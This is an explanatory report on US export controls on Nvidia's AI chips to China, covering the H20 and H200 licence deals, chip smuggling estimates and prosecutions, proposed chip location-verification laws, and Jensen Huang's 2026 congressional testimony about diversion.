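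Nvidia answered such criticism with Huang's argument for keeping developers on American technology. In August, it also said that the H20 was "not a military product". This statement describes the chip's market but doesn't address the concern about military-civil fusion.

The five senators had treated "the importance that the PRC places on access" to chips like the H20 as evidence of the chips' value. Within days, Chinese regulators began to discourage companies from buying the H20.

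### Beijing's response

On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had "back doors", hidden features that would let outsiders track the chip or shut it down. The regulator cited calls in Congress for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or "kill switches".

In August, Chinese authorities urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, and asked some to justify their orders. Lutnick's remark about addiction had reportedly offended officials in Beijing. Nvidia told some suppliers to pause work on the chip. According to IFP, regulators had banned imports of the H20 by December, ostensibly to promote domestic chips.

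The security questions may have been sincere, but they also served Beijing's interests. Beijing wanted customers for Huawei, and appearing indifferent to the H20 could improve its position in the trade talks. Miller, Heim and Schneider (2025) discussed why China was publicly playing down its interest in the chip, and whether high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools might matter even more than Nvidia's chips. China can't yet make enough high-bandwidth memory and had reportedly asked Washington to relax the controls on it.

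Nvidia sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter that ended in late July 2025. In the next quarter, it sold about $50 million worth of H20s. A 15% share of those sales would have been worth $7.5 million. At roughly $12,000 per chip, the price implied by the big order from earlier in the year, Nvidia sold about 4,000 chips, compared with the 1.3 million Chinese companies had wanted. The reversal therefore brought very few H20s to China, and after the summer of 2025 this was mostly because of Beijing's actions.

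### The H200 and the 25% payment

On December 8, 2025, after an October summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The US government would receive 25% of the proceeds, which Trump called a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

The H200's score is 6.7 times the H20's. The Institute for Progress had estimated a day earlier that Chinese developers with H200s could match American training clusters for about 50% more money. It also estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would have at least 21 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Unrestricted H200 sales could shrink this lead to between 6.7 and 1.2 times, depending on how many chips China bought and how well American companies used the newest features of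 Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* described the H200 as substantially more powerful than any AI chip previously available for export to China. This is correct for memory, but it overlooks the computing speed of the H800, which was about as fast as the H100 and which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023.

In a December 12 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), seven Democratic senators asked Lutnick which statute allowed the 25% payment, how many H200s he planned to approve and whether he would license a sale to DeepSeek. The Office of Rep. Amo (2026) called the payment "likely illegal" in a January 12 House letter, under the same ban on licence fees that senators had cited against the 15% deal.

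The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its rule a day later. It had previously reviewed licence applications for such chips with a presumption of denial. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it judges each application on its merits if the chip scores below 21,000 and has memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule included a memory bandwidth test, as the Institute for Progress had urged, but loosened the controls. AMD's MI325X scores 20,800 and moves about 6,000 gigabytes per second, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, so BIS apparently set the limits to fit chips already on sale.

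An applicant's exports of a given chip to China may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers since the chip's launch, and they may not delay American orders. The seller must certify that the chips are not for military users and that no military user or company on the Entity List will get remote access to them. It must also list the buyer's intended cloud customers from China and certain other countries. These terms address the senators' worry about military-civil fusion more directly than anything in the H20 deal, but much of the information has to come from the Chinese buyer. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications.

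An independent American laboratory must also test samples from every shipment, and must do so in the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States before they go to China, and the government charges a 25% tariff when they arrive. Because the tariff is formally a tax on imports, it avoids both the ban on licence fees and the constitutional bar on export taxes. Opponents can reply that the chips enter the United States only because BIS requires it.

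Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). David Sacks had said that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, 2026).

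### Deliveries up to December 2026

Sacks was largely right. The Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Kessler told a House committee in July 2026 that the number of chips shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s on the mainland, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Washington had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each. Beijing wanted the two companies to keep most of the chips outside the mainland, to protect the market for domestic chipmakers, and told companies they could ship the chips to Hong Kong.

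Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China under licence in the quarter ending October 25, 2026. On November 17 it said it had stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, interim chief executive during Huang's brief absence, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia left these sales out of its forecast.

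Reuters had reported earlier in November that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all of them, each would have cost $4,000, a third of the price of the much weaker H20. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of those chips as sales or the count is too high.

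Nvidia stopped sales while it still had American permission to sell, most likely because of Beijing's restrictions, though political pressure in Washington may have contributed. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). In early December 2026, Nvidia had announced no plan to resume sales.

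## Chip smuggling and the senators' later challenges to Nvidia

Nvidia's chips can reach China through diversion as well as licensed sales. Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a forbidden buyer or country after an apparently lawful sale. In May 2025, two months before his Beijing trip, Huang told reporters there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He said a Grace Blackwell system, a cabinet full of Nvidia's newest chips, weighed nearly two tons and would not fit in a backpack. He added that customers wanted to keep buying from Nvidia and so would "monitor themselves very carefully". Banks and Warren quoted these remarks ten months later in a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

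Weight is not much of an obstacle to smuggling, since smugglers use air freight and a standard server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms. Huang's point about self-interest is better, because a company that Nvidia catches diverting chips can lose its supply. But that risk deters only buyers who expect to order again, and the owners of a shell company can abandon it after one shipment.

### How a chip reaches a forbidden buyer

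Nvidia sells many of its chips to companies that build them into computers, as Huang told senators (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026). A server maker might then sell the machines to a company in Malaysia that promises to run them in its own data centre. In 2025 most such sales needed no licence. The Malaysian company, or a shell company that buys from it, then sends the servers on to China, often through Hong Kong and under a false description. This last shipment is usually the illegal step. By then two or three firms stand between Nvidia and the user, and the earlier ones hold papers for a lawful sale.

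Unlike smuggling, renting servers in Malaysia to a Chinese company is generally lawful, because no controlled chip enters China. The company uses the servers over the internet or sends engineers with its data on hard drives. In May 2025, however, BIS warned that a provider may need a licence if it knows that a customer is training a model for military purposes. Since October 2023 BIS has also required a licence for sales of advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips go.

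A Chinese developer gets much the same result from renting chips abroad as from smuggling them, since it can take the trained model home. For Washington, rented chips are less bad than smuggled ones because the provider can cut off a customer and inspectors can visit the building. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, grouped smuggling with "remote access workarounds" as ways to "evade or outright violate" the controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Renting usually evades the controls without violating them.

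### Estimates of the scale

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made an early estimate of chip smuggling in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so they worked largely from press reports of individual deals and signs of a resale market in China. The range is wide mostly because they had to judge how much smuggling no one had noticed.

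The Financial Times took a narrower approach, examining sales contracts and company filings, and concluded that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's AI processors had reached China in the three months after the Trump administration tightened controls in spring 2025. A server with eight B200s, one of the Blackwell chips that Nvidia may not sell to China, costs roughly $500,000, so $1 billion would buy about 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips. The estimate is a minimum because the newspaper could count only deals that left evidence.

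Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 is much larger than either figure, but it covers several years and counts one B200 as more than two H100s. The three estimates are therefore compatible, though they share some evidence and so don't independently confirm one another.

*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together provide almost half of China's AI computing power. If Epoch AI is right that smuggled chips make up a third of the computing power inside China, rented chips abroad would add roughly a quarter to the computing power inside the country. If smuggling stopped completely, Chinese developers would still have the rented chips, and probably more reason to rent.

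### Convictions and charges

The best proof of diversion comes from guilty pleas that the Justice Department announced in December 2025. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. The scheme was still running in May when Huang said there was no evidence of diversion, although the pleas were not yet public.

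In August 2025, prosecutors in California charged two people with shipping tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. In November, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over 400 A100s that allegedly reached China and over attempts to send H100s and H200s there.

The largest case came in March 2026, when the Justice Department charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its co-founders. Prosecutors allege that the men used shell companies and overseas fronts to hide the real buyers of servers containing H200s and B200s. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia was a defendant. Banks and Warren put the value of the servers at about $510 million, whereas Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) referred to "billions of dollars worth" of servers. The larger figure probably covers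 two years of purchases by the alleged scheme's main buyer in Southeast Asia, while the smaller one probably covers only shipments to China during a few weeks in spring 2025. If prosecutors prove the smaller figure, a single channel moved half of the Financial Times' total in a fraction of the time, and the newspaper's estimate was very likely too low.

### The March 2026 letter to the Commerce Department

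Banks and Warren wrote to Lutnick on March 23, days after the indictment. They asked him to pause and review all active licences for advanced Nvidia chips going to China and to intermediaries in Southeast Asia, and to renew none until BIS had checked the users in person. They also wanted future licences for those intermediaries to include commitments that outsiders could audit, and to be revoked automatically if a breach was proven. Finally, they asked Lutnick to determine whether statements about diversion by Nvidia's leaders, including Huang, were "materially false or misleading", and whether they had influenced licensing decisions.

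The senators argued that reporting available in May 2025 already contradicted Huang's claim that there was "no evidence". Singapore was investigating possible fraud in shipments of Nvidia chips, Malaysia's GPU imports had risen more than 3,000 percent in a year, and Chinese engineers were arriving in Malaysia with hard drives. The Singapore investigation is the strongest evidence against Huang's claim, because the authorities there suspected that someone had lied about where the servers would end up. The Malaysian evidence is weaker. The country was building many data centres, which explains at least part of its imports, and the engineers were presumably renting computing power there.

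Whether Huang misled licensing officials is harder to establish. He made the quoted remarks to reporters, not in a licence application, and the US government had its own sources. By 2024 it was investigating one of Nvidia's customers for diversion, so the officials on that case knew without Huang that the problem might exist. His assurances could have mattered more to the political leaders who approved the H20 and H200 sales, but that depends on what Nvidia told them in private.

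The letter also contains a legal point that became important in December. Under BIS rules, "knowledge" of a violation includes awareness of a high probability that it has happened or will happen. Investigators can infer that awareness from a person's "conscious disregard" of facts or "willful avoidance" of them, so a company can't protect itself by declining to look for violations.

Nvidia sold H200s to China under licence later that year, so Lutnick evidently put the licences on hold only briefly, if at all.

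### Two bills

Banks and Warren had already tried to change the law. Banks sponsored the GAIN AI Act with Warren's support, and the Senate added it to its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. To get a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China or another country under a US arms embargo, a chipmaker would have had to certify that it had offered them to American customers first and had no backlog of American orders. The act addressed shortages and would have done little about smuggling.

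Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve others, so the bill would solve a nonexistent problem and restrict competition worldwide. On December 3, 2025, Huang called the proposal even more harmful than the diffusion rule. Fortune reported that he met with the Banking Committee's Republicans behind closed doors that day. Negotiators left the proposal out of the final defence bill that month, and it did not become law. If Nvidia was right that American buyers never wait behind Chinese ones, the company should have found this easy to certify. BIS still adopted part of the idea in its January 2026 rule for the H200, which forbids sales to China that delay American orders.

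In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips be equipped with location verification before export. Exporters would also have to tell BIS promptly if they learned that a chip had been diverted from its declared destination or tampered with.

A trusted server can check a chip's location without satellite positioning. The server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip to a server in Singapore takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip can be no more than 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up,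 so the chip can't appear closer than it is unless someone extracts its key.

Nvidia objected to building tracking or remote shut-off features into its hardware, arguing that attackers could exploit them and that foreign customers would stop trusting American chips. The concern about trust was reasonable, since Chinese regulators cited calls for location tracking when they summoned the company in July 2025. But much of Nvidia's public argument was about "kill switches", which a location check doesn't have to include. A location check also wouldn't stop a Chinese company from renting a chip in Malaysia, because the chip would stay in its permitted location.

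The bill was still before Congress at the time of the December 2026 hearing, as was the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales. Both have bipartisan support, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling into China* (2026). Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

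### Megaspeed

The customer the government was investigating was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with close links to China. According to Grunewald, it bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such renting can be lawful, so the more important questions are whether Megaspeed's ultimate parent is in China, in which case the sales would have needed licences, and whether some of the servers were sent to China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

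Huang told senators in December 2026 that he had learned of the US investigation in 2024, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia later inspected Megaspeed's data centres and came to suspect that its customer "did not want us to look at some of the boxes", as Mollman quoted Huang. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

When Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, he already knew that the U.S. government suspected a major customer, which Nvidia cut off about a month later. The investigation alone did not prove diversion, and the inspections may have come after his remark. But his listeners would have wanted to know about the investigation.

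### From refusal to testimony

On June 4, 2026, Warren invited Huang to testify a week later about export controls and Nvidia's business in China. The invitation, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), offered him five minutes to speak before senators questioned him. Huang wrote that he was "unable to attend" and offered Warren a tour of Nvidia's headquarters, according to Domino Theory's *Jensen Huang Ducks Senate Hearing on AI*.

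In November he lost the option of staying away. He resigned under scrutiny over Megaspeed and returned soon afterwards, following what PBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang expected to testify in Senate hearing* (2026) called "an unusual push" from President Trump. Lawmakers saw a security risk in his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, with whom he had at times left his phones and computers. US officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang said he had never given her sensitive information and had not believed she was a spy.

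On December 1, four House members questioned Huang in private for nearly 12 hours, and their accounts of what he conceded differed. Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026) treated his remarks as an admission about Nvidia's own chips, but Representative Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, said Huang had meant some chips, not necessarily Nvidia's. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness". According to *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang* (Paoletto, 2026), Mast also said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had "absolutely" contradicted Huang the next day. On one point, lawmakers said Huang had described Teter as responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he was not in charge of it.

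At the Senate hearing on December 3, Huang clarified that he meant Nvidia's chips, telling Scott he now believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He blamed a complicated supply chain with "sources of leakages" and insisted that Nvidia had complied with every export control law. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* contrasted his repeated "I do not recall" in the House with his earlier certainty that China was neither getting smuggled Nvidia chips nor using American chips to train its weapons.

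Huang said in his written statement that he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that "it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China. Even if that is true, it doesn't settle whether Nvidia complied, because the BIS definition of knowledge also covers cases where a company chose to ignore a high probability of diversion. Compliance therefore depends more on what Nvidia's staff suspected about Megaspeed before June 2025, and what they did about it, than on what Huang believed.

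Huang also described Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia has deployed to help detect smuggling by locating its chips. This weakens the case that location checks are impractical. However, the fleet-monitoring software that Nvidia presented in December 2025, apparently the same product, was optional for customers, and smugglers would not install it. Nvidia has also created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls. Huang said that no company could stop smuggling alone.

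Warren accused Huang of lying repeatedly as part of a "deliberate strategy" to make billions from the diversion of chips to China. Huang replied, "It was not a lie," and said he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips. His reply covers only Megaspeed, whereas in May 2025 he had denied that there was evidence of "any" diversion.

Banks also questioned Huang at the hearing and afterwards accused him of dismissing national security warnings. The headline of Banks's interview that evening, PBS News' *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'* (2026), attributes to him the stronger claim that Huang knew about the chips. *GOP Sen. Jim Banks says 'good chance' Jensen Huang lied to Senate* (Parks, 2026) reports that Banks told CNN he saw "inconsistencies" in the testimony and a "good chance" that Huang had lied. The public evidence shows that Huang had reason to be suspicious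 in May 2025, but it does not yet show that he knew of a particular diverted shipment.

A Justice Department official has said that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The weight of that statement depends on how thoroughly anyone has investigated. When Warren asked Huang whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about chip smuggling, he answered, "Not that I recall," according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. He added that, to his knowledge, law enforcement had not asked him to preserve or hand over records. Scott demanded that Nvidia preserve its records, and the committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he failed to appear on December 17. Senators could then ask Lutnick whether Huang's assurances had affected the licences, the question Banks and Warren had asked in March.
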